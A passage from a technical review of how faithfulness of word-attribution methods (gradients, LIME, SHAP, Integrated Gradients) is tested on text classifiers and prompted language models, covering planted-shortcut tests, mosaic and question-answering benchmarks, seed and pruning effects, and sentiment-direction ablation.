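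GPT-4's own deletion score is more surprising. On newsgroup posts classified by BERT, the words it chose had a comprehensiveness of 0.58, lower than Shapley values (0.89) and LIME (0.69) but higher than the better of the two gradient methods (0.27). GPT-4 had no access to the classifier's internals, so its ranking was an informed estimate of which words should matter.

One explanation is that the classifier relied on much the same words as a competent reader would, and GPT-4 guessed them. If so, plausibility and faithfulness coincide because of how this particular classifier behaves. They would diverge for a classifier that used a shortcut, but Lu and Ma's comparison does not include a classifier with a known shortcut. The test may also partly explain the gradient methods' low scores, because it replaces words with padding, which resembles how LIME and Shapley values are calculated.

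Kamp and colleagues tested what sufficiency, a deletion metric, can show about human rationales. They fine-tuned four small language models on six datasets, including SST and e-SNLI, and measured the sufficiency of the words people had marked. If low sufficiency scores identified informative rationales, models should classify those examples well and benefit from learning which words people marked. Neither expectation held consistently. Training the models to attend to the marked words raised average performance in only six to eight of 14 task versions, depending on the model.

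Models tended to predict more accurately on examples with high sufficiency scores, even though high scores suggest that the rationale is inadequate. A BERT model that detected arguments was 62 percentage points more accurate on examples in the top tenth of sufficiency scores than on those in the bottom tenth. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the influence of the words outside the rationale rather than how informative the rationale is.

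Part of this pattern may result from how sufficiency is calculated, which is the probability of the correct label given the full text minus its probability given the rationale alone. Suppose the rationale alone gives the correct label a probability of 0.6. Sufficiency is 0.3 if the full text raises that probability to 0.9, making the prediction correct, and −0.5 if the full text lowers it to 0.1, making the prediction wrong. Correct predictions therefore tend to have higher sufficiency scores regardless of how informative the rationales are.

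When models were given only the words that people had marked as rationales, without the surrounding text, BERT was generally less confident in the correct label, while ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, was generally more confident. The rationales were the same for both models, so a researcher could not have used them to determine which model depended on the context.

*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) compares plausibility, or agreement with human rationales, with how well circuits preserve a model's behaviour. Circuits are small parts of a network that should reproduce its behaviour when the rest is switched off. RoBERTa models had some of the highest agreement with human rationales, but their circuits often preserved comparatively little of the models' behaviour. Several BERT models showed the opposite pattern, and the two measures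 had no consistent relation across all the models.

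## Tests in which the decisive words are known

If researchers plant a word that reveals the label and check that the model uses it, they know which word a faithful attribution should rank first. Sarpong and Commey value such tests because human rationales alone cannot provide a controlled answer.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues set out the procedure in six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a token "#0" that always means "negative" and a token "#1" that always means "positive".
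2. Copy random sentences from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random positions, and change the labels to match. "A dull film" might become "a dull #1 film" with the label "positive". Add these copies to the training data, and build a test set in which every sentence contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the model trained on the mixed data relies on the shortcut.
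5. Run each attribution method on the test sentences and rank the tokens.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

The copies made each training set 20% larger. The planted tokens do not occur in the original data, so no ordinary sentence contradicts the rule.

They tested three types of shortcut:

- **Single token:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label by itself.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another planted token is also in the sentence.
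- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token types imitate shortcuts that classifiers learn from real data. Some BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" is uninformative without the words after it. Bastings and colleagues also inserted single tokens into ordinary sentences without changing the labels, so that the model would not treat one planted token as a signal by itself.

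The main measure is precision, which for a two-token shortcut is the share of the two top-ranked tokens that are planted. A second measure is how far down the ranking a reader has to go to find all the planted tokens.

### Checking that the model uses it

A model may not learn a shortcut that is present in its training data. If the model ignored "#1", an attribution that ranked "#1" last would be correct, but the test would penalise that attribution. Without step 4, the researcher is only assuming that the model relies on "#1".

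Bastings and colleagues checked whether the models relied on the planted tokens by testing them on sentences that contained those tokens. They used three datasets (SST-2, longer IMDB film reviews and toxic comments) with three shortcuts each. On all nine test sets, the models trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. Since the latter did no better than guessing, the other words don't predict the labels, and the near-perfect scores must come from the planted tokens. Planting the shortcuts lowered accuracy on ordinary SST-2 sentences by only 0.6 points on average, so the models could still do the original task.

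In about half of the sentences with a planted token, the label indicated by the token matches the original label by chance, so ordinary words may also have supported the prediction. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they used only sentences in which the two labels differed.

The check is weaker for the token-in-context shortcut. Every planted test sentence contains both tokens, so a model that relied on "#1" alone would also score 100%. Training sentences with only one of the tokens make this less likely, but the two accuracy figures cannot rule it out. For such a model, a faithful attribution would have a precision of only about 0.5. Testing the model on sentences with "#1" alone would settle the question, because a model that needs both tokens should classify those sentences by sentiment.

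### Results on SST-2

The two models were BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence one token at a time. These are some of the precision scores on SST-2:

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
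| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, marker baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

(The gradient methods explain the logit. The marker is the one for unknown words in the LSTM and the mask marker in BERT. LIME used 3,000 altered sentences and replaced words with the unknown-word marker. Random scores for the LSTM had a precision of 0.06 to 0.10.)

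The best method depends on the model. Gradient times input always ranked the single planted token first in the LSTM, but did so in only 29% of sentences in BERT. The length of the gradient was almost perfect for BERT, but in the LSTM it typically found only one of two planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because of connections that carry information past each layer, but they did not test this.

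A method that finds a single-token shortcut may also fail when the shortcut depends on two tokens. On the LSTM, the score for gradient times input fell from 1.00 to 0.76 on SST-2 when the shortcut needed a second token, and from 1.00 to 0.35 on the longer IMDB reviews.

A method's settings matter as much as the method itself. For BERT, taking the mean of the gradient instead of its length lowers precision on the single-token shortcut from 0.99 to 0.41. Replacing the all-zero baseline input with mask markers raises the precision of Integrated Gradients from 0.29 to 0.71, and then explaining the probability instead of the logit lowers it to 0.48. On the token-in-context shortcut, LIME scores 0.88 with unknown-word markers, 0.62 with mask markers and 0.63 with deletion. The fine-tuning inputs included unknown-word markers, so these probably disturbed the model less.

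Bastings and colleagues recommend using the length of the gradient to search a BERT classifier for simple combinations of tokens. This measure would find the token "#1" but not show which label it makes more likely. All their results come from one training run per model.

### Shortcuts that only sometimes decide

An artificial token that always determines the label is an extreme case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, instead used actors' names in IMDB reviews. They put one actor's name into positive training reviews and another's into negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, to classify two-sentence excerpts.

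When the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, the model's accuracy on positive test reviews was 84.1% with their original names and 54.3% with the name it had seen in negative reviews. For negative reviews, the misleading name lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review that contained a misleading name.

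Eshuijs and colleagues then compared three methods by how well their scores separated the planted name from a random name in the same 1,000 reviews. LIME and the researchers' own method, Head-based Token Attribution, both did better than Integrated Gradients. Head-based Token Attribution calculates word scores from the attention heads that push the model towards a label. It separated the names by a wider margin than LIME and needed one model run instead of LIME's 3,000. But the researchers designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes the same planted names, so its success on this test does not show that it would find other shortcuts.

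Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, but by only 6 when the identified attention heads were switched off. This shows that much of the names' effect passes through these heads, and it is stronger causal evidence than a test of accuracy alone provides.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies a known-answer test to features inside a model rather than to words. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The test uses 100 pairs of texts, with one small edit separating the two texts in each pair, and measures whether SHAP gives higher scores to the features the edit affects than to randomly chosen ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52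 for removals.

The near-chance result for removals is hard to interpret because the check in step 4 only partly succeeded. The output moved in the expected direction for only 77% of the removals and 70% of the insertions. For the other pairs, the researcher knows what changed in the text but has less reason to believe that the model used it as intended.

### Joining sentences with different labels

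Some tests establish only which part of a text should matter. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart et al., 2024) joins sentences from different classes into a "mosaic". An SST-2 mosaic has two positive and two negative sentences in random order. An attribution for the class "negative" should give positive scores to the negative sentences and negative scores to the positive ones.

For sentence $i$, let $P_i$ be the sum of the positive scores and $N_i$ the size of the sum of the negative ones, both divided by the sentence's length. If $C$ is the set of sentences from the class being explained, the score is in effect

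$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} P_i + \sum_{i \notin C} N_i}{\sum_i (P_i + N_i)}$$

In an invented example, a mosaic has one sentence of each class. The negative sentence has $P = 0.6$ and $N = 0.1$, and the positive one has $P = 0.1$ and $N = 0.2$. The attribution for "negative" gets a score of (0.6 + 0.2)/1.0 = 0.8. Random attributions would get about 0.5.

Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with separate models for SST-2, IMDB and a dataset of tweets labelled with six emotions. On 1,746 SST-2 mosaics, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.918 and LIME 0.902. The plain gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values that uses gradients) were all close to 0.5. Integrated Gradients and LIME also scored highest on the other two datasets, although LIME scored higher than Integrated Gradients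 on IMDB, 0.852 to 0.830.

The poor result for the plain gradient does not contradict its success in the planted-token test. Mariotti and colleagues took the mean of the gradient because they needed signed scores, and Bastings and colleagues also got poor results with the mean.

A mosaic's labels show which sentences the dataset counts as evidence, but not which words the model used. Mariotti and colleagues reduced this problem by including only sentences that the model classifies correctly when given each sentence by itself. Integrated Gradients scored 0.91 on the trained model and 0.51 on a model with random weights, so the score depends on what the model has learned.

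But even a correctly classified sentence can contain evidence for both classes. In the earlier sentence about a film that "doesn't care about" intelligent humor, TextFocus would penalise a positive score for "intelligent" even if that score were faithful. Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge that reviews with mixed opinions can distort the TextFocus score.

The model also has to process four unrelated sentences at once, unlike in its training data. To test whether this matters, Mariotti and colleagues repeated one sentence several times in a mosaic and found that the ranking of its words changed little from copy to copy. This shows that position has little effect, but a mosaic of identical sentences contains no conflict between classes. They also reordered the sentences in mixed mosaics and saw no significant difference.

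### Finding the sentence with the answer

*QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) builds a similar test from SQuAD, the dataset behind QNLI. The model receives a question and a whole paragraph and predicts whether the paragraph contains the answer. When it correctly predicts yes, the sentence with the answer should have the highest attribution score. Scoring whole sentences avoids having to decide whether "1911" or "opened" is the better evidence in the library example.

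They used two models, a RoBERTa classifier trained on this yes-or-no task and an ALBERT model trained to find the answer itself. The paragraphs had about five sentences on average. The table gives the percentage of SQuAD paragraphs in which each method ranked the right sentence first, when the score for a sentence is the sum of its token scores:

| Method | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 74.7 | 91.1 |
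| SmoothGrad | 61.0 | 91.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 66.7 | 85.9 |
| LIME, 100 samples | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| SHAP, 100 samples | 54.9 | 65.9 |
| Random | 24.6 | 25.4 |

Rychener and colleagues conclude that methods with access to a model's internals are considerably more faithful than LIME and SHAP. But they could run LIME and SHAP with only 100 samples, and the default for LIME is 5,000. Increasing LIME from 10 samples to 100 raised its score on RoBERTa from 37.7 to 58.0, so more samples might have narrowed the gap.

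Another test checked whether the models relied on the answer sentence. Keeping only that sentence lowered RoBERTa's probability of "yes" by an average of 0.03, so the sentence was nearly always enough for the model to predict "yes". Removing it lowered the probability by 0.62 on average. Because RoBERTa's probabilities in this test were almost always close to 0 or 1, this means that it still predicted "yes" for about 38% of paragraphs after the answer sentence was removed.

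If a classifier still predicts "yes" after the answer sentence is removed, some other sentence was also enough for that prediction. A classifier that accepts any year as the answer to a "When" question would do this if another sentence also contained a year. An attribution that pointed to the other year could be faithful and still be scored as wrong. The test would be more reliable if it used only paragraphs in which removing the answer sentence changes the prediction.

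*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) criticises the QUACKIE benchmark for not identifying individual words. Its dataset has 1,610 sentences, each in a male, a female and a non-binary version that differ only in gendered words. BERT has to tell the versions apart. In "She touches the heart of her Aunt", the relevant words are "She", "her" and "Aunt". A model that classifies such sentences correctly must use at least one of the gendered words, but it need not use all of them.

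Wilming and colleagues test whether an attribution finds the words associated with the label in the data, not whether it reflects what the model used. An attribution that gave all the weight to "She" might describe BERT perfectly and still miss two of the three words. They found that methods identified the gendered words better when training had also updated BERT's embedding layers, even though the models were about equally accurate. This suggests that the result depends on how the model represents words as well as on the attribution method.

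### Data with nothing to find

A test can also use data with no evidence for the labels. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained models on sequences of 20 tokens. One dataset consisted of periods and commas, another of periods and the words "table" and "the", and a third of different punctuation marks in random order. The labels were random, so no token or position predicted them, and the models did no better than chance.

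For each test sequence, they recorded which token a method ranked first. Over many sequences, each position should come first equally often. They measured the distance between this even distribution and the actual one, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. Each figure combines ten training runs:

| Method | Words and periods, BERT | Words and periods, ModernBERT | Periods and commas, BERT | Periods and commas, ModernBERT | Mixed punctuation, BERT | Mixed punctuation, ModernBERT |
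|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Average of six methods | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six columns. It strongly favoured the start of the sequence for periods and commas in ModernBERT. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two datasets and the same on the third, but more bias towards particular tokens on all three.

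These distances combine the effects of the method and the model, so Kamp and colleagues also measured how far each method's choices differed from those of the other methods on the same model. In all six cases, the method that differed most was also the most biased by position. They infer that an unusual explanation may be more likely to be wrong. But although random labels mean that the data favored no position, the model could still respond more to the first token because of its pretraining, and a method that detected this would be faithful.

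Kamp and colleagues also require a top token from each method even if no token matters. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method on the mixed punctuation, so these metrics did not reveal the biased gradient. This is reasonable, since removing tokens hardly changed the output. But a user who saw only the highlighted token would not know that its score might be negligible.

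In a second experiment, the models detected statements about cause and effect with F1 scores above 0.98. Each input had three sentences of the same class, and the test set included all six orders of every set of three, so if one sentence provides the strongest evidence, it should come first, middle and last equally often. Attributions for BERT slightly favoured the last sentence, especially when the input contained no causal statement. ModernBERT showed less position bias overall.

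### Whether a planted token is too easy

Success on a planted token such as "#1" does not show that a method can explain a MultiNLI prediction. Leave-one-out should find a single planted token easily, because deleting it removes the only evidence for the label, but it can miss redundant words such as "dull" and "tedious". A decision about entailment can also depend on how the meanings of many words interact, which a meaningless token does not test.

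Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. In 71% of the SST-2 sentences, gradient times input for BERT missed the single token that determined the label. The method is meant to predict the effect of erasing a word, and erasing this token should have a large effect whenever it contradicts the rest of the sentence. A developer using these scores to find a shortcut would usually look in the wrong place, and there is no reason to expect the method to become reliable when the evidence is more complex.

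Still, the failure applies to a particular model, shortcut and set of options, so it would be a mistake to reject a whole family of methods because one version failed. Gradient times input found the single token every time in the LSTM, and Integrated Gradients improved greatly with a different baseline input.

Planted tests could resemble entailment more closely if the label depended on both sentences. A researcher could insert one artificial token into some premises and another into some hypotheses, and label an example "contradiction" only when both appear. This would also test whether methods that score pairs of words find the right pair. Adding a second pair of tokens that is also sufficient for the label would show how a method divides credit between the two pairs.

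More realistic shortcuts, however, make the right answer less certain. When Eshuijs and colleagues put each name in only 0.1% of the training reviews and let 20% of those reviews have the opposite label, a misleading name lowered accuracy by just 4 points. The name must have affected some predictions, but it did not change the predicted label in most reviews, so researchers can no longer assume that it belongs at the top of every ranking.

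## Whether results hold for other models, tasks and samples

In the planted-token tests, the best attribution method depended on the model. Much smaller changes, such as retraining the same classifier from a different random seed, can also alter a result.

### The same classifier, trained twice

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each as classifiers on SST-2 and three other datasets. They trained each classifier twice, changing only the random starting values of the layers on top of the pretrained model. On SST-2, the two versions gave the same label to between 93% and 96% of test sentences.

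For each sentence, they took the top quarter of the tokens in each version's attribution and divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in either. Identical lists would score 100, and random ones about 14. Kernel SHAP scored 63 for BERT, so the two lists shared roughly three quarters of their tokens. Integrated Gradients scored only 37 for RoBERTa.

In one example, two versions of a classifier both label a sentence containing "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. For one version, the plain gradient's top tokens include "substance", "rather" and "coloring", which come after that phrase. For the other, they include "suspense", "heart" and both pieces of "deftly". Only "at" and "yarn" appear in both lists.

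Zafar and colleagues regard such differences as a failure of the attribution methods, arguing that two models with the same predictions should have the same explanations. But the two versions agree on most labels, not on every possible input, and a sentence often contains several words that could support its label. If one version relies on "deftly" and the other on "suspense", their attributions can differ and both be faithful. A researcher could test this by deleting each version's top-ranked words from both versions' inputs. If each set of deletions affected the version it came from more than the other, at least part of the disagreement would reflect a real difference between the models.

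They also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose top layers had been reset to random values. These are the overlap scores on SST-2:

| Method | BERT, trained twice | BERT, trained and reset | RoBERTa, trained twice | RoBERTa, trained and reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 63 | 69 | 53 | 63 |
| SmoothGrad | 68 | 74 | 63 | 72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53 | 49 | 37 | 45 |
| Kernel SHAP | 63 | 23 | 65 | 22 |

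With the gradient methods, the highlights for a trained classifier overlap about as much with those for a reset copy as with those for a second trained version, which suggests that they hardly depend on what the classifier learned. However, the reset copies kept everything below the top layers, and their accuracies on SST-2 were 21%, 22%, 30% and 80%. Guessing would give about 50%, so these models could still separate positive from negative reviews, though three had mostly swapped the labels. The gradient methods in this comparison used lengths, which have no sign, so swapping the labels would barely affect their rankings. It would affect Kernel SHAP's signed scores, which probably explains part of its low overlap.

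The ranking of methods was steadier than the attributions. In a test that removed top-ranked tokens until the label changed, Kernel SHAP did best in all 16 combinations of dataset and model. For BERT on SST-2, the test had to remove 22% of the tokens when it used Kernel SHAP's ranking, compared with 38% for Integrated Gradients and 61% for a random ranking. But the test replaced removed tokens with the unknown-word marker, as Kernel SHAP did when calculating its scores, so Kernel SHAP's lead might shrink if the test replaced tokens with something else.

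### Changing the wording

In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (April 2026), Sakib, Wang and colleagues tested whether SHAP attributions on SST-2 remain stable when the wording changes. They made "paraphrases" by giving each word a 20% chance of being replaced with a synonym. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of pairs of inputs with the same label. For BERT, it fell from 0.110 on the original test inputs to 0.095 on the altered ones.

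This score compares different sentences that share a label, first among the originals and then among the altered versions, rather than comparing each sentence with its own paraphrase. For example, "dull" might correctly get all the credit in both "Dull from start to finish" and "The ending is dull". If the word scores are matched by position, the cosine is still 0, because "dull" comes first in one sentence and fourth in the other. A low score therefore does not prove instability, and the fall of 0.015 does not show that any sentence's explanation changed. A more direct test would match each word with its replacement and compare their scores.

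The fidelity scores are a bigger concern. On the original test inputs they were 0.020 for BERT, 0.005 for DistilBERT and 0.0025 for RoBERTa. The paper defines fidelity in two ways, as the average fall in the predicted class's probability after masking the five top-ranked tokens, and as a correlation between sums of SHAP scores and the model's logits.

If the scores are falls in probability, masking the five most important tokens made BERT only two percentage points less confident. This is hard to reconcile with Zafar and colleagues' finding that removing 22% of the tokens, about four words of a 19-word sentence, typically changed BERT's label. Sakib and colleagues apparently split the larger SST-2 training set, since their 53,879 training and 13,470 test examples add up to 67,349. That set contains many short phrases, and masking five tokens would blank out some of them completely, which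 makes the small drop even stranger.

Several faults could produce such numbers. The classifiers might be so confident that their probabilities barely change, or 100 model runs per input might be too few to find the important tokens. A classifier whose head had not been trained properly would give probabilities near 0.5 for every input. If the numbers are correlations instead, values near zero would mean that the SHAP scores are almost unrelated to the output they are supposed to explain.

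Until the cause is known, the stability scores are weak evidence of why the models made their predictions. RoBERTa had the highest stability and the lowest fidelity. An attribution method can easily be stable without being faithful. If it always gave the first word a score of 1 and every other word 0, its scores would be perfectly stable but useless as explanations.

### What 50, 100 or 200 examples can resolve

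If the results on $n$ examples have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of their average is $s/\sqrt{n}$, and the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times that. The table gives this margin for three kinds of result. The standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1 are invented for illustration.

| Examples | A percentage near 50% | Average comprehensiveness, $s = 0.3$ | Difference between two methods on the same inputs, $s = 0.1$ |
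|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | ±0.083 | ±0.028 |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±0.059 | ±0.020 |
| 200 | ±6.9 points | ±0.042 | ±0.014 |
| 872 (the SST-2 validation set) | ±3.3 points | ±0.020 | ±0.007 |

With 50 examples, a method that finds a planted word 55% of the time can't be distinguished from one that finds it 45% of the time, unless both run on the same examples and mostly succeed on the same ones. Using the same examples helps because hard ones then lower both scores. Even then, 200 examples are too few to distinguish two methods whose scores differ by 0.01. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many examples.

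These margins account for chance only when all the examples come from the same source. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) ran the language model Qwen2.5-3B with the same prompt on two balanced SST-2 samples of 600 examples each. Accuracy was 91.0% on the validation-set sample and 81.7% on the training-set sample. This difference persisted in larger samples, and chance would rarely produce one of more than four points.

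One possible cause is that the validation set has only full sentences, while the larger training set also has phrases. But a smaller model from the same family scored about 90% on both samples, so phrases can't be the only cause.

### When the classifier is a prompted model

A fine-tuned BERT classifier has one output per class. A prompted model receives the review with an instruction, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", and predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 152,000 for Qwen-3. The researcher has to decide which tokens count as an answer. In Qwen2.5, for example, "positive" with a space before it is a different token from "positive" without one.

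Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, explain the difference between the log-probabilities of two answer tokens. If $z$ is the model's final vector and $u_+$ and $u_-$ are the weights for the two tokens, then

$$\log P(+) - \log P(-) = z \cdot (u_+ - u_-)$$

This is the same kind of contrast as entailment against neutral in MultiNLI. Every other token in the vocabulary cancels out, so the contrast can't show when another token, such as "The", was a more likely start to the reply. A similarity score for STS-B is harder to explain, because "3.8" is usually several tokens. One option is to ask the model for a whole number from 0 to 5 and explain the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

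When a model is prompted with a question such as "Is this review positive or negative?", the question is part of the input. Deleting "negative" from it may change the answer a great deal, although the word is not evidence about the review. With a 19-word review and this six-word question, the input has 25 words, so the top 20% is five words, and two of them might be "positive" and "negative". An attribution that ranks these words highly can be faithful but give the user no information about the review. Two studies of the same model may therefore disagree just because one scored the whole prompt and the other scored only the review.

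Accuracy also depends on the wording of the instruction. Khan and colleagues tried four similar instructions on SST-2, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B ranged from 79.2% to 87.8%. In another experiment on 5,000 examples, they replaced the rule "choose the likelier label" with a cut-off learned from labelled data, which raised accuracy from 81.0% to 91.3%. The model had separated the classes well but favoured one label too strongly. This bias would affect a deletion test that counts label flips, since removing words that support the favoured label would rarely flip the prediction.

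Public benchmarks are also open to data contamination, because the text used to train a large language model may include SST-2 sentences or MultiNLI pairs with their labels. If the model has memorised an answer, its accuracy overstates how well it can do the task. Deletion results may also mislead. Every word might look important because removing any one stops the model from recognising the sentence, or none might because the model still recalls the label. Testing the same model on newly written reviews, which it cannot have memorised, would help to detect this.

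### Removing attention layers

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (June 2026), Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues examined how shrinking a prompted model by removing attention layers affects explanations. Tokens exchange information in these layers, and removing them saves memory and computation. The researchers used five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and removed up to 16 of their 32 or 36 attention layers, starting with those that changed their input least.

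The eight datasets covered sentiment (SST-2, Rotten Tomatoes and TweetEval), entailment (RTE, another GLUE task) and question answering (BoolQ, OpenBookQA and two versions of ARC). On 200 examples from each, Tropeano and colleagues scored the words of the whole prompt with LIME and Kernel SHAP, then averaged the results over three random seeds. These are some of their LIME results on SST-2:

| Model | Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
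|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0 | 0.494 | 0.108 | 0.052 |
| Llama-2 7B | 12 | 0.491 | −0.012 | −0.110 |
| Llama-2 7B | 16 | 0.491 | 0.246 | 0.115 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0.689 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0.790 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0 | 0.899 | 0.391 | 0.350 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 12 | 0.900 | 0.335 | 0.328 |

Llama-2 did no better than guessing on SST-2, both before and after layers were removed, probably because it gave nearly every sentence the same label. Its accuracy stayed the same while its comprehensiveness fell below zero and then rose to more than twice the original value. Removing one layer from Mistral raised accuracy by ten points and more than halved comprehensiveness. These results support Tropeano and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy does not reliably indicate how deletion scores change when a model gets smaller.

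Tropeano and colleagues also conclude that pruning can make explanations less faithful, but this is harder to establish. Both metrics subtract probabilities, so scores tend to shrink when a model becomes less confident, which Tropeano and colleagues suggest is a partial cause. Edin and colleagues showed that the range of possible scores also differs between models. Even before pruning, LIME's comprehensiveness on SST-2 was about 0.11 for three of the models and 0.35 to 0.39 for the two Qwen models. Scoring a random ranking of words on each pruned model would help show whether LIME had become worse at finding important words or the model had become less sensitive to all deletions.

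### Explaining one model with another

Many companies let customers use a language model without giving them access to its internals, so researchers sometimes study an open model instead and hope that its explanations also apply to the closed one. Chlenski and colleagues tested this, also in June 2026, on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, all released in 2024 or 2025.

None of their datasets is one of the four GLUE tasks. Their main dataset is BoolQ, in which a model answers a yes-or-no question about a passage, and they also used ANLI, which has the same three classes as MultiNLI. They removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in log-odds. For each pair of models, they then calculated $r^2$, the square of the Pearson correlation, both for the original log-odds and for these leave-one-out scores. The medians over all pairs on BoolQ were:

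| Comparison | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts, removing sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All prompts, removing words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Only prompts whose answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Only prompts whose answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is "true" and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is "false" and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

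In the top row, the models' answers (log-odds) correlate much more strongly than their explanations (leave-one-out scores). Part of this gap arises because two models that usually answer correctly both have high log-odds for "true" questions and low log-odds for "false" ones, which produces a strong correlation even if their confidence is unrelated within each group. Leave-one-out scores are differences, so this contrast between the groups cancels out. Within one group, the gap nearly disappears, and it reverses when both models are right.

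Random variation in the outputs can't explain the models' disagreement about attributions, which had a median $r^2$ of 0.451, because repeating the measurements gave an $r^2$ of at least 0.913. The figure of 0.168 for single words is more relevant to SST-2 and MultiNLI, where attributions usually score words. It means that one model's word scores account for only about a sixth of the variation in another's.

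An open model may still identify the sentence that most influences a closed model. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of the passage most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for chance. On the remaining prompts, it was right only 47% of the time.

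Attention weights agreed far more closely between open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904. But they accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in leave-one-out scores, so this agreement is no reason to trust them as explanations.

### A direction for sentiment

Explanations can also point to an internal part of the model instead of to words. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a single direction that represents sentiment in the vectors of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models. One method took the average vector for positive adjectives in simple invented reviews and subtracted the average vector for negative ones. Four other methods gave similar directions.

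To test whether a model uses the direction, they removed it. If $h$ is a token's vector and $u$ is the sentiment direction with length 1, the new vector is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

and everything at right angles to $u$ stays the same. This test is called ablation. Unlike deleting words, it leaves the text intact.

Tigges and colleagues ran the experiment on treebank reviews with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters, which they prompted by adding "Review Sentiment:". They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction from every token in every layer lowered accuracy to 62%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

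Removing the direction only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%. The model had apparently stored the sentiment of the preceding words at the comma and used it from there. Attributions to words and to internal positions can therefore differ without either being wrong. Leave-one-out might rank an adjective first because it supplied the sentiment, while a method that starts in a middle layer might rank the comma first because the sentiment was stored there.

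The experiment has some weaknesses. It used only correctly classified reviews, so accuracy could only fall. The direction came from a method that searches for the strongest effect on the output, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that this method can overfit or produce unusual internal vectors. The random directions are also a weak control, because a model's vectors may extend only slightly along a random direction, so removing it would change them very little.

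Khan and colleagues addressed this last weakness in two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They removed a group of directions for emotions such as joy and anger, which together captured 41% to 50% of a sentiment direction calculated from SST-2. In the smaller model, this changed the internal vectors about six times as much as removing the same number of random directions, so they removed the emotion directions less strongly until both changes were the same size.

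On tweets, removing the emotion directions reduced accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing random ones. On SST-2, the extra losses were only 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only the tweets showed a clear effect, even though both datasets test whether a text is positive or negative.

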